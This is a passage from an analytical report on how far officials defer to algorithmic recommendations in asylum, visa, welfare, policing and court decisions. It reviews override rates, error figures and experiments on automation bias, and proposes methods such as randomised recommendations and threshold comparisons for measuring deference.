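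The real share is probably higher, because ACS went live on 27 April and the period therefore includes just over three months of use. At the same monthly average, that would be about 55,000 cases and a share of 0.4 per cent. Some of those cases may not have had a transcript to summarise, which would raise the share further. If ACS produced only 20,000 summaries, for example, the specialists checked 1 per cent of them.

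The main difference from the pilot remains despite these corrections. In 2024 a specialist read every summary before a caseworker could use it, but since the rollout nearly all summaries have gone to caseworkers without that check.

### The Home Office's reply and the inspector's view

In April, before the error figures came out, Norris set out the department's position that ACS is an aid and caseworkers cannot use it to decide a claim. Norris said they must read the evidence, and that routine quality checks assess whether they considered all the documents submitted. Illingworth reports that ministers relied on the same checks in letters that June and August.

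The check is useful against a caseworker who never opened the transcript, but much weaker against one who read the pages the summary led her to and missed page 31, since she did in a sense consider the document. Alsherif and Deen add that nobody requires caseworkers to verify the tools' output against the source. This is compatible with Norris's answer, because caseworkers can have a duty to read the transcript without having to compare it with the summary line by line.

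The department also relies on caseworkers to report problems. Its feedback inbox for ACS received only seven reports in four months, although 45 of 203 summaries had failed, which suggests that most bad summaries go unnoticed or unreported. Norris said in April that specialist testing of APS was continuing, but by August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that it had stopped. A ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* page says the department logs every question caseworkers put to APS and can audit them, so an investigator could in principle repeat a question and compare the answer with the country note.

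Tuckett's inspectors finished their fieldwork in 2025, so he took no position on how the summary tool worked in full use. He described AI in asylum casework as "in its infancy" and found that the effectiveness and reliability of APS varied. In the inspectorate's survey, 95 of 252 caseworkers had used APS and only 6 had used ACS. Of the 138 who gave an opinion on the AI tools they used, 72 agreed that the tools were accurate and relevant, 21 disagreed and the rest were neutral. Inspectors also found that some staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in interviews and decision letters, which the department does not allow.

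His findings on working conditions may matter more for ACS than his short passage on AI. Of the caseworkers surveyed, 84 per cent thought senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output, while 2 per cent thought they prioritised quality. Inspectors read files in which interviewers had asked applicants to keep their answers short. A summary of such an interview is based on an incomplete transcript, and the caseworker who reads the summary has a strong reason to save time.

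### How a similarity score becomes a fingerprint match

With ACS, an official can go back to the original evidence in the file. Other software produces what Palmiotto calls automated evidence, which an official may have no practical way to check.

Eurodac is the EU's database of fingerprints from asylum applicants and some other migrants. A match, or "hit", can show that an applicant previously claimed asylum or crossed the border in another member state, which may then be responsible for the claim. An official may therefore send the applicant there without examining why they fled.

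Fingerprint software calculates how similar two sets of prints are rather than checking whether they are identical, because no two impressions of the same finger are exactly alike. The system's operator chooses the similarity score above which two sets count as a match. Raising this threshold reduces false matches between strangers, but it also misses more people whose prints are in the database, especially if work or injury has worn down their fingertips.

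The threshold matters more in a large database, because each search compares the newcomer with every record and even a tiny error rate per comparison can add up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the database holds 5 million people and the threshold lets through one false match in every 100 million comparisons. About one in 20 people who had never been registered would get a false match. A stricter threshold that let through one in 10 billion would reduce this to about one in 2,000.

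The official who handles the claim usually sees a hit but not the score behind it, so a match just above the threshold looks the same as a very strong one. The 2013 regulation that governed Eurodac until June 2026 dealt with this by requiring a trained fingerprint expert in the receiving country to check the result immediately. Unlike the asylum official, the expert can compare the prints without relying on the score. If the threshold is strict and the expert actually compares the prints, it is reasonable for the official to rely on the hit, and it would be odd to call the decision de facto automated just because the official never disagrees.

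A correct match still proves only that the same person gave both sets of prints. It cannot show that a clerk abroad attached the right date or name to the record, and an official can question those details without knowing anything about fingerprints. The regulation that replaced the 2013 one also adds facial images to the database. The Canadian case of the two Somali sisters shows the risk of treating a facial comparison as being as strong as a match of ten fingers.

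### Dialect recognition in Germany

The German asylum office's dialect program is less reliable than fingerprint matching, and officials use it on a question with less definite answers. The office introduced it in 2017, mainly to check where applicants without identity papers come from. The applicant describes a picture over the telephone for a couple of minutes, and the program analyzes the recording.

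In 2018 the office put the program's error rate at about 15 per cent. An official can't work out from that rate alone how likely a particular applicant is to be lying. Suppose 1,000 people say they grew up speaking Levantine Arabic, and 900 are telling the truth. If the program is wrong 15 per cent of the time in both groups, it will contradict 135 of the truthful applicants and 85 of the 100 others. About 61 per cent of the applicants it contradicts would be telling the truth. That share depends on how many claims are false, which the office cannot know in advance.

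Even when the program identifies a person's dialect correctly, the result does not prove their nationality. People speak Levantine Arabic in Lebanon and Jordan as well as Syria. A Syrian who grew up in Kuwait may have a Gulf accent, and someone who has lived among speakers of several dialects may speak a mixture. The program's percentages for each dialect describe a short sample of speech, although they look like precise measurements of the person's background.

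The office treats the result as one indication to weigh with the interview and any documents. This is the right rule, but the result's weight depends on what else is in the file. If the applicant has a genuine passport, the official can disregard a strange dialect estimate. But the program is mainly used for people without papers, whose files contain the least other evidence. The official can ask about streets, schools and food in the town the applicant names, or commission a linguist. If the official does neither, a mistaken estimate may be the only evidence of the applicant's origin that seems objective.

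Software can also produce evidence about whether a story is believable. Dutch asylum officials use a program called Casematcher to find earlier claims that resemble a new one. In an editorial described in EIN's 2025 article, the Helen Bamber Foundation, a refugee charity, and academic collaborators warn of a "credibility paradox", in which an official may think a story is copied if it resembles earlier claims and unlikely if it is unusual. But people who flee the same militia should tell similar stories, and a true account can be unusual. The list of similar cases is therefore poor evidence of a lie unless the official also finds something else, such as identical wording or a detail the applicant could not have witnessed.

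## How can deference be told apart from agreement?

Officials who defer to software and officials who independently agree with it leave the same record. The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of recommendations that officials depart from. A low rate, which critics often cite as a sign that the software is effectively making the decisions, is weaker evidence than it seems because it depends on what the authority counts and does not show whether officials overruled the right recommendations.

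### What the reported rates count

Polish job centres introduced a profiling tool in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the kinds of help they could apply for. The software took eight facts, such as age and education, from existing records, and a counsellor entered answers to 16 more questions during an interview. The software then proposed a group, which the counsellor could change. Counsellors did so in 0.58 per cent of cases, according to a 2015 ministry document cited in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska). *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) gives a looser figure of below 4 per cent, so the lower rate may describe only the tool's early period.

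The same ministry document shows that 49.3 per cent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. This is compatible with the 0.58 per cent figure because there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor in 2014, and 0.58 per cent of 234 is between one and two changes per counsellor.

The recorded rate also misses some of the counsellors' influence. They could affect the result through the answers they entered, and a counsellor who steered the software towards a result and then accepted it was counted as agreeing. For example, the list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness. Some counsellors chose the nearest available answer, while others made sure that a homeless person ended up in the group furthest from the labour market, whatever the score. A later study, *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), found that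 staff worked around the tool "without overtly correcting it".

Poland no longer uses the tool. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have specified the data the tool used, and the government then decided to abolish the tool by December 2019.

Police in Spain are usually said to accept 95 per cent of the scores produced by VioGén, software in use since 2007. Officers question a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner, and the software estimates her risk of further abuse, which helps determine how much protection she receives. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) took the figure from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona and did not measure it again. In one passage the audit gives it as the share of scores accepted, but in another as the share of officers who chose not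 to alter the score. The Polish figures show how much those two shares can differ.

AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) also relies on a 2014 study. The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports an acceptance rate of about 95 per cent without explaining how it was counted. Several sources may therefore appear to agree only because they draw on one measurement that is more than ten years old.

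The overall acceptance rate also doesn't show whether officers raised or lowered the scores they changed. According to AlgorithmWatch, officers can raise a score if they think the danger is greater. In November 2024 about 85 per cent of the more than 100,000 active cases were classed as facing little risk, so the most important figure is how often officers raised those low scores. In January 2025 the government announced VioGén 2, which can no longer label a woman as facing no risk and requires police to enter more information. The old acceptance rate may not apply to the new version, because officers now respond to different scores.

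RisCanvi, a tool used in Catalonia's prisons, estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend or behave dangerously in other ways (Martínez Garay, 2025, *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*). An independent audit of its predictions, published in 2024, found biases towards certain groups and high rates of both false alarms and missed cases, according to Martínez Cristóbal (2026) in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*. These findings suggest that prison staff often have good reason to question the software, but they do not show how often staff did so. Martínez Cristóbal concludes that human oversight fails in practice, but he bases this on laws, audits and institutional documents, which can explain why staff might defer without measuring how many do.

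### Two offices that agree equally often

Even a carefully counted override rate is weak evidence of the quality of review. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 recommendations to approve or refuse, of which 100 are wrong, and each office overrules 50. Officials in office A study the files, and most of the recommendations they overrule are wrong, while those in office B pick 50 files at random.

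| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the software | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong recommendations overruled | 45 | About 5 |
| Correct recommendations overruled | 5 | About 45 |
| Wrong final decisions | 60 | About 140 |

Office A removes 45 of the software's 100 errors and adds 5 of its own, which leaves 60. Office B removes about 5 and adds about 45, so it makes more errors than the software would alone. In general, if officials overrule *n* recommendations and *c* of those were wrong, the number of errors changes by *n* − 2*c*. Overruling therefore reduces errors only if more than half of the overruled recommendations were wrong.

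Office B is an exaggerated example, but real reviewers can also intervene in the wrong cases. In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate (summarised in Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*).

A low override rate is more informative when the software's error rate is also known. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and officials overrule only 50, at least 50 errors remain, however skilled the officials are. This makes the Polish rate look worse. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the ministry first tuned the formula to put 60 per cent of people in the middle group and 20 per cent in each of the other two, without a statistical analysis of what people needed. It would be surprising if such a formula suited more than 99 per cent of them.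 Counsellors' control over the answers could also partly explain the low rate, since they could have corrected some results before the software produced them.

Migration authorities can rarely count their errors reliably, because they can't observe what refused applicants would have done if accepted. A measure of deference should therefore not depend on knowing which decisions were correct.

### Influence on a single file

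The counterfactual test of changing only the recommendation provides such a measure. For one file, define the tool's influence as:

Influence = P(refusal if the tool recommends refusal) − P(refusal if the tool recommends approval)

P is probability, and everything else about the file and the officer's working conditions stays the same. Lee and colleagues define nearly the same quantity, algorithmic sensitivity, as the average change in outcomes when officials see a more favourable score.

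Suppose the office could give the file of the visa applicant with the large recent deposit to 200 similar officers. One hundred see a recommendation to refuse, and 70 of them refuse. The other hundred see a recommendation to approve, and 20 of them refuse. The influence is 0.70 − 0.20, or 0.50. If no officer reacts by doing the opposite of what the tool recommends, about 20 in every 100 officers would refuse her whatever the tool recommended, 30 would approve her regardless, and 50 would do whatever it recommended.

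An influence of 0 means that changing the recommendation does not change the chance of refusal, though that chance could still be high. If 95 in 100 officers refuse a forged application whichever recommendation they see, then 95 per cent of them agree with a tool that recommends refusal, without deferring to it. An influence of 1 means that every officer refuses when the tool recommends refusal and none does when it recommends approval. Influence would be negative if officers distrusted the tool so much that they tended to do the opposite of what it recommended.

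A high influence value on one finely balanced file does not establish de facto automation. Influence that stays close to 1 on files with strong papers, which officers would almost always approve if left alone, is much more worrying. An average can hide this pattern, because a value of 0.5 could mean that the tool settles half the files and has no effect on the rest, or that it moderately affects all of them. Anyone who calculates an average should therefore also calculate it separately for strong, weak and borderline files.

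Ordinary statistics cannot supply the two probabilities, because each file receives only one recommendation and one decision. Croydon's refusal rate was 48 percentage points higher for red visit visa applications than for green ones, but this difference doesn't measure the rating's influence because it compares different applicants.

### Ways to estimate it

The cleanest method is to randomise which recommendation officials see with each file. The groups of files should then be alike on average, so a difference in refusals comes from the recommendation. This measures the recommendation's average influence, not its influence on any one person. The method raises an ethical problem because the authority would have to show some officials an unfavourable recommendation that it had no reason to believe. It could use copies of closed files instead, but officials may behave differently when they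 know that no applicant is waiting for an answer.

Withholding the recommendation from a random half of the files is easier to justify, but it measures the effect of having the tool at all, which is a slightly different question. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Imai and colleagues that randomly provided or withheld a risk assessment when judges made pretrial decisions. Providing it had little overall effect on those decisions. An overall effect near zero can still hide opposite effects that cancel out. If a visa tool leads officers to refuse 30 more people with weak papers and 30 fewer with strong ones, the refusal rate stays the same although the tool has changed 60 decisions.

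An authority can also test officers by planting errors, for example 40 wrong recommendations among 2,000 real ones, and stopping any mistaken decision before it takes effect. If officers catch 10, they have missed three quarters of the planted errors, which a 99 per cent agreement rate could not have revealed. The test shows how well officers catch that kind of error, but not how they handle subtler ones, and it provides little evidence of their influence on cases where the tool is right. Officers who know about the test may also read more carefully while it lasts.

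A tool's real errors sometimes provide evidence similar to that from planted ones. Lee and colleagues cite a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues of workers who screened calls to a child welfare hotline. The workers were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was an incorrect estimate of risk, even though overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They may have missed some errors, but they did not follow the score blindly.

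When a tool's recommendation changes at a fixed score, researchers can compare cases just above and below that threshold. Suppose a visa tool recommends refusal at 70 points. Applicants with 69 and 70 points should have similar cases, so if officers refuse 20 per cent at 69 and 45 per cent at 70, the recommendation raises the refusal rate by roughly 25 percentage points near the threshold. This method doesn't require misleading officers, and the authority may already hold the data. Hausman's study of American detention decisions applied the same logic to decisions before and after a software change.

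This estimate applies only to people near the threshold, not to someone with 95 points, whose file might lead to refusal under any recommendation. It also fails if officials can push people across the line, as Polish counsellors could have done if they knew how each answer affected the score. If crossing the line also triggers extra checks, as a red rating did in Britain, the jump measures the combined effect of the recommendation and the checks. An officer who can see the exact score may not treat 69 and 70 very differently, and a small jump would then show only that the label had little effect beyond that of the score.

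Review times are the easiest evidence to collect and the least direct. According to the ministry's figures, 69 per cent of Polish profiling interviews in 2015 took four minutes or less. That leaves at most 15 seconds for each of the 16 questions that needed an answer from the counsellor, so counsellors probably did not ask some of them. A very short time can rule out a full review, but a longer one doesn't prove that a full review took place, because an officer may spend 20 minutes looking for reasons to support the tool's recommendation, or may leave the file open during lunch. Review times are most useful for choosing which offices to test by another method.

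### The admissions experiment

Lee and colleagues avoided the ethical problem of showing people worse recommendations. They worked with a highly selective American university that gave admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 with each application, based on the applicant's predicted chance of admission, to help them direct their attention.

The researchers trained two models on the same kinds of information, one using a single year of past applications and the other using two. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73.2 per cent of applicants. For each of the 19,545 applications in the 2022 regular round, officers saw a score from one of the models, chosen at random, and did not know which model it came from. Officers therefore saw better scores for some applicants than for others with equally good applications, though nobody received a score from a model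 known to be worse.

Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the better score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33. This estimate is compatible with no effect, but it rules out an average effect much larger than one percentage point.

Yet admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores influenced decisions, but the same pattern would appear if officers had ignored the scores and admitted strong applicants on their own judgment. The experiment shows agreement without much detectable deference. A researcher with only the ordinary records would have seen decisions follow the scores and might have concluded that officers were deferring to them.

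The result is less reassuring than it looks because officers admitted only about 4 per cent of these applicants. An increase of one percentage point, which is near the limit of what the data allow, would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The scores also differed by only one or two points in most cases, and larger differences produced an erratic pattern. The table of results by size of difference appears to have the wrong sign for half the groups, given the admission rates printed beside them. With the signs corrected, a score three points better was associated with more admissions, whichever model gave it, but a score five points better was associated with fewer. If officers were deferring to the score, the effect should have grown with the difference.

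Officers may have given the score little weight, or given it real weight but disregarded small differences. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also did not compare a recommendation to admit with a recommendation to reject. The study shows that officials can remain largely independent of a score, but it does not show that they usually do. The university never used the score as a cut-off, and experienced officers read essays and reference letters alongside it. A visa officer who has a daily target and needs a manager's approval to depart from a recommendation to refuse works under very different conditions.

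### What migration authorities would need to publish

AlgorithmWatch's *The algorithmic administration* points out that the public often does not know whether authorities leave decisions to algorithms, and suggests a public register of systems. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, goes further and proposes that American agencies keep a dossier on each AI system, recording its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. The register and the dossiers would help outsiders learn which software was in use at a given time, but measuring deference also requires data on what officials did with the output.

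| What the authority would publish | What others could work out |
|---|---|
| Each type of recommendation against the final decision, by office and software version | Override rates in each direction |
| Changes that officials made to the input data before the final recommendation | Departures that the override rate misses |
| Independent re-examination of a random sample of accepted and overruled recommendations | Whether an office resembles A or B |
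| Decisions by narrow score band, with the threshold and the dates of any change | Influence near the threshold |
| Decisions under each randomly assigned recommendation | Average influence in the tested files |
| Review times for accepted and overruled recommendations | Whether officials had time to read the file |

Reviewers need to sample accepted recommendations as well as overruled ones. Overruled recommendations can show where officials wrongly rejected the software's advice, but not where they let its errors through. Reviewers should also judge each file before they see the recommendation or the original decision, because their own deference could otherwise affect how many errors they find.

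Most of these figures would not help an applicant manipulate the software. The Home Office withheld details of how IPIC selects cases because people might use them to avoid enforcement, but a count of accepted and rejected recommendations reveals neither the filters nor the ranking. Score bands are more sensitive because they could expose a threshold, so an authority could give them to an independent researcher and publish only the size of the jump.

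Some authorities would have to create the evidence as well as publish it. IPIC, for example, produces recommendations from rules and may have no scores with which to compare cases just above and below a threshold. Even a complete record of caseworkers' responses would not show how much they rely on the tool unless the Home Office randomly varied or withheld some of its recommendations.

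## Why do officials follow recommendations?

The usual explanation is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when available information shows that it is wrong. Researchers have documented it in aviation and health care. *'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) quotes an early definition, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

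Automation bias can cause errors of commission and errors of omission. An officer makes an error of commission by refusing a visa because of a high-risk mark when the papers show that the applicant is reliable. An officer makes an error of omission by missing a forged bank statement because the software did not flag it. Experiments on public decisions mostly test errors of commission by giving participants doubtful advice and seeing whether they follow it. The experiments are therefore better evidence about refusals than about the quick approval of green files in Croydon.

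### Advice from a computer and advice from an expert

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested whether people defer to an algorithm because it is an algorithm. Dutch participants assessed teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence they were given. Participants who were told the prediction came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those who were told it came from a human expert.

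A second experiment, which also varied the teacher's ethnic background, gave the same result. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice only when it matches their beliefs or stereotypes.

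When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the design with civil servants, they again found no special deference to algorithms, but unlike the earlier participants, the civil servants did not follow advice selectively by ethnicity. The study took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used a discriminatory risk model and wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also have differed from the public before the scandal.

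For de facto automation, how often officials defer to an algorithm matters more than whether they defer to it more than to a human expert. Suppose 60 of 100 officials accept a mistaken prediction from an algorithm, and 60 of another 100 accept the same mistake from an expert. Officials are no more deferential to the algorithm, but it has still led 60 of them to the wrong result. Software also repeats its mistakes in every office that uses it, while the errors of separate human advisers partly cancel out.

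### Police officers and their own hunches

Selten and colleagues ran their experiment with 124 Dutch police officers, roughly three in ten of those they invited. Each officer read up to three scenarios, about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, in which they helped to fence off the area. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of two locations. In the robbery scenario, one location was close to the highway, which officers had told the researchers was the likely escape route. The researchers randomised whether the system recommended the location that fitted officers' professional intuition, and whether it gave a reason.

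Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. The average was about 5.3 when the recommendation matched their intuition. When it did not, the average was 5.0 with an explanation and 4.7 without one. After adjusting for repeated answers from the same people, Selten and colleagues estimate that a mismatch lowered trust by 0.38 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). Explanations had no detectable effect on trust.

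They conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias rather than automation bias. The figures support a weaker claim, because officers still rated advice that went against their intuition above the middle of the scale. Trust is also an attitude, and it was only modestly linked to behaviour. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 1.28 times the odds of following the advice. Even if trust caused all of that difference, a 0.38-point difference in trust would change the odds by only about 10 per cent, equivalent to 62 rather than 60 officers in 100 following the advice.

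The link between trusting recommendations and following them is also ambiguous. An officer who trusts a recommendation to watch the highway, and then does so, might have gone there anyway. One group of officers chose a location without a recommendation, and comparing them with the others could have shown how often the advice changed where an officer went. The researchers left that group out of the analysis because it was not relevant to their preregistered hypotheses.

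Another policing experiment also suggests that trust in software is a poor measure of how well people rely on it. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) gave retired police officers and lay people explanations in text, pictures or both. The combined explanations raised the retired officers' trust in the software but did not improve their decisions.

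### Overseers who knew that the AI might discriminate

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024) reports a much larger experiment by the European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each professional decided 12 times which of two applicants to hire for an arithmetic task or to lend money to. The applicants were real people who had already done the task or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

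One group of 460 participants chose without AI. Another 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two systems about equally, but not much. Even when the AI put one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Most would have earned more by following every recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it would help.

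This weak influence still changed who was at a disadvantage. Without AI, participants favoured women over men with otherwise similar profiles. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI reversed it and also led to discrimination against Italians. A slight influence in the same direction on every choice adds up over thousands of choices. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment shows that oversight can fail even when the overseers reject a large share of the advice.

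The evidence for selective adherence is more doubtful. Gaudeul and colleagues write that participants followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own. But participants' stated preferences predicted their choices just as strongly without AI as with either system. A recruiter who prefers German applicants will often agree with an AI that favours Germans, even without looking at its grades.

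Advice had a more visible effect in a hiring experiment described in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The study's senior author was Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with simulated AI suggestions that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. Their choices mirrored the bias in the suggestions. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants could follow a biased suggestion without passing over anyone better qualified. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, applicants differed in education, income and interview score, which gave participants other reasons to choose between them.

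### When monitors step in

Officials may be more willing to use a recommendation when they have the power to change it. In Sele and Chugunova (2024), *Putting a human in the loop*, 292 people did a prediction task online and chose between advice from an algorithm and equally accurate advice from another participant. For some, the chosen advice was final, while others could adjust it. Participants chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time, and the option to adjust raised that share by 7 percentage points.

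Sele and Chugunova found that this extra use reduced accuracy, because participants intervened less often when the recommendations were least accurate. Participants also followed the algorithm's recommendations more closely than human ones. This seems to contradict Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, but participants in this study had picked their own adviser, so those who saw the algorithm's advice were mostly people who already preferred it.

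A monitor can miss the worst recommendations without being biased towards machines. Recognising a bad prediction takes an independent idea of the right answer, and a monitor without one may "correct" a good prediction as readily as a bad one. In a summary for an Oxford law blog, Sele and Chugunova say the balance probably depends on how reliable the tool is, how expert the monitor is and whether the monitor can make sense of the data behind the recommendation.

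### Hotline workers and judges

Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect the county should investigate. A tool helps them by using administrative records to score the risk to the child. A technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores, which allowed De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) to compare workers' decisions with both the displayed score and the one it should have shown. Workers resisted the wrong scores, probably because they also knew what the caller had alleged, which the score did not take into account, and could notice when a low score did not fit a serious allegation.

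Cheng and colleagues, as summarised by Lee and colleagues, found that in the same county the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation would have been 20 per cent if the algorithm had decided alone. Workers' decisions reduced it to 9 per cent. The smaller gap shows that workers were not copying the score, though it does not prove that their decisions were more accurate.

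American judges also often depart from the risk scores that courts use to predict reoffending or failure to appear. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on these scores, found high override rates and, at most, modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The review is selective, and nearly all of its evidence is American. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Stevenson and Doleac in Virginia, where higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. But judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time.

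Officials who often override recommendations do not necessarily improve decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied bail decisions and found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that it lacked and to react less to striking events.

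Dyevre and Shahvaroughi offer a simple way to express the difference:

Algorithm's prediction = f(X)

Judge's prediction = g(X, U, ε)

X stands for recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history. U stands for useful facts the algorithm does not have, such as a defendant's expression of remorse, and ε stands for noise, such as the judge's tiredness. The functions f and g describe how the algorithm and the judge turn this information into a prediction. Overrides prompted by U tend to improve accuracy, while those prompted by ε tend to reduce it. The hotline workers who resisted wrong scores probably had a lot of U, while most judges in the bail study seem to have responded largely to ε.

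A judge may also have reasons to depart from an accurate prediction, because a sentence can serve retribution or deterrence as well as prevention. Advice can weaken these reasons even when nobody trusts it blindly. Lee and colleagues cite laboratory work by Green and Chen in which risk assessments changed how much weight people gave to risk compared with other considerations. In the visa office, an officer who disbelieves the high-risk mark may still spend all four minutes thinking about overstaying and never consider the sister the applicant wants to visit.

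### Why the results differ

Access to other information explains much of the contrast. Hotline workers could weigh the score against an allegation, whereas participants choosing between equally qualified candidates had no other relevant information to consider alongside the AI's suggestion. The pattern also appears outside child welfare. Lee and colleagues report a trial at Georgia State University in which advisers used an algorithm to find students who needed help. About two thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information the algorithm did not have.

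Expertise has a less consistent effect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people from the United States Military Academy were less prone to automation bias than the general public, and offers training in decision-making and in AI as an explanation. But people were not randomly assigned to the academy, so its members may have differed from the public before training. The paper also warns that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion. The bail judges, for example, were experienced professionals, but most would have done better to override less.

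The experiments involved much lower stakes than real cases. Bankers in the Joint Research Centre's study earned about €4 on average, while a hotline worker's mistake could leave a child in danger. High stakes may make people read more carefully, but may also make them look for something to rely on. None of these studies varied only the stakes, so the separate effect of stakes remains unknown.

Feedback can increase or decrease reliance on an algorithm. Lee and colleagues note that people often discount an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it still outperforms the human alternative. A long run of correct advice may increase reliance. Selten and colleagues observe that automation bias occurs mainly in fields where people have used highly reliable systems for a long time. The officers in their study saw a new system at most three times. An official who has seen 500 sensible recommendations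 may check the next one less carefully, so short experiments may underestimate automation bias in an established system.

Many officials get little feedback on their decisions. Judges who detain a defendant and visa officers who refuse an applicant cannot learn what that person would otherwise have done. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals complained that they rarely found out whether their own decisions or the AI's had been right, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

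The experiments are also an imperfect guide to language models. The participants who assessed teachers could see the contradictory evidence, and none of these studies tested caseworkers who relied on a machine-written summary. If such a summary left out the contradictory evidence, even a caseworker sceptical of computers might not notice.

### When departing uses up time

Officials may also follow advice they believe is wrong. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) uses the example of homelessness services to explain how this can be rational. A standing rule gives a scarce place in transitional housing to the most vulnerable household. A caseworker sometimes thinks another household would benefit more, but can override the rule only so many times because places, working time and managers' tolerance are limited.

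Each override therefore has a price, which is the loss of the chance to use it later. The caseworker should override only if the gain in the present case is at least

Threshold = V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1)

Here τ is the number of decisions left, including the current one, and k is the number of overrides left. V is the total benefit the caseworker can expect from the remaining decisions. The threshold is the difference in V between entering those decisions with k overrides and with k − 1.

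Suppose a caseworker has two decisions and one override left. In half of cases, the algorithm's recommendation is right and an override would gain nothing. In a quarter, an override would gain 2 points of welfare, and in another quarter, 10. Saving the override for the final case therefore has an expected gain of 3 points (a quarter of 2 plus a quarter of 10). The caseworker should override now if the gain is 10 but save the override if the gain is 2, even though they know the recommendation gives the worse result. The record would then show agreement that automation bias did not cause.

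Pokharel and colleagues also prove that raising the stakes of all cases equally does not lead to more overrides as long as the number of permitted overrides stays the same. If every possible gain became ten times larger, the threshold would rise from 3 to 30, and the caseworker would still let a gain of 20 go. The spread of the gains matters instead, because it makes sense to save overrides when a few cases offer enormous gains and to use them early when the gains are all similar.

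In records from St Louis, caseworkers departed from the standing rule in favour of a type of accommodation more often when recent exits had freed places there, and less often when it was congested. Departures also peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year. This fits the idea that caseworkers ration their discretion, although staffing and intake schedules could produce the same timing. The researchers reconstructed the rule from past decisions, so the caseworkers had not seen a recommendation in each case. The data are therefore evidence about how officials use discretion when places are scarce, and only indirect evidence about how they respond to software.

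Visa officers are usually short of time. An officer might have 400 minutes for 40 files, and need 8 minutes to follow a recommendation but 20 to depart from it, because a departure requires written reasons and a manager's approval. Following all 40 recommendations would take 320 minutes. Each departure adds 12 minutes, so the remaining 80 minutes allow only six. If the officer notices ten bad recommendations, four of them will stand. Raising the target by one eighth, to 45 files, leaves 40 spare minutes and halves the number of errors the officer can correct, from six to three.

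The working conditions in this example resemble those that inspectors found in Croydon and in asylum casework. But the inspectors did not measure whether officers followed more recommendations when their targets rose, so the effect of caseloads on deference is still an inference. Extra steps also do not always stop officials from overriding a recommendation. Workers at the Allegheny hotline overrode wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval, though they might have done so more often without that requirement.

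### Blame and the Kentucky bail recommendations

Departing from a recommendation can expose an official to blame, as well as take time. A judge who releases a defendant may be named in newspapers if the defendant then commits a violent crime, but nobody will ever know if the judge detains someone who would have behaved well. A recommendation to release can make the judge more willing to do so, even if it adds no new information about the defendant, because the judge can point to it if something goes wrong.

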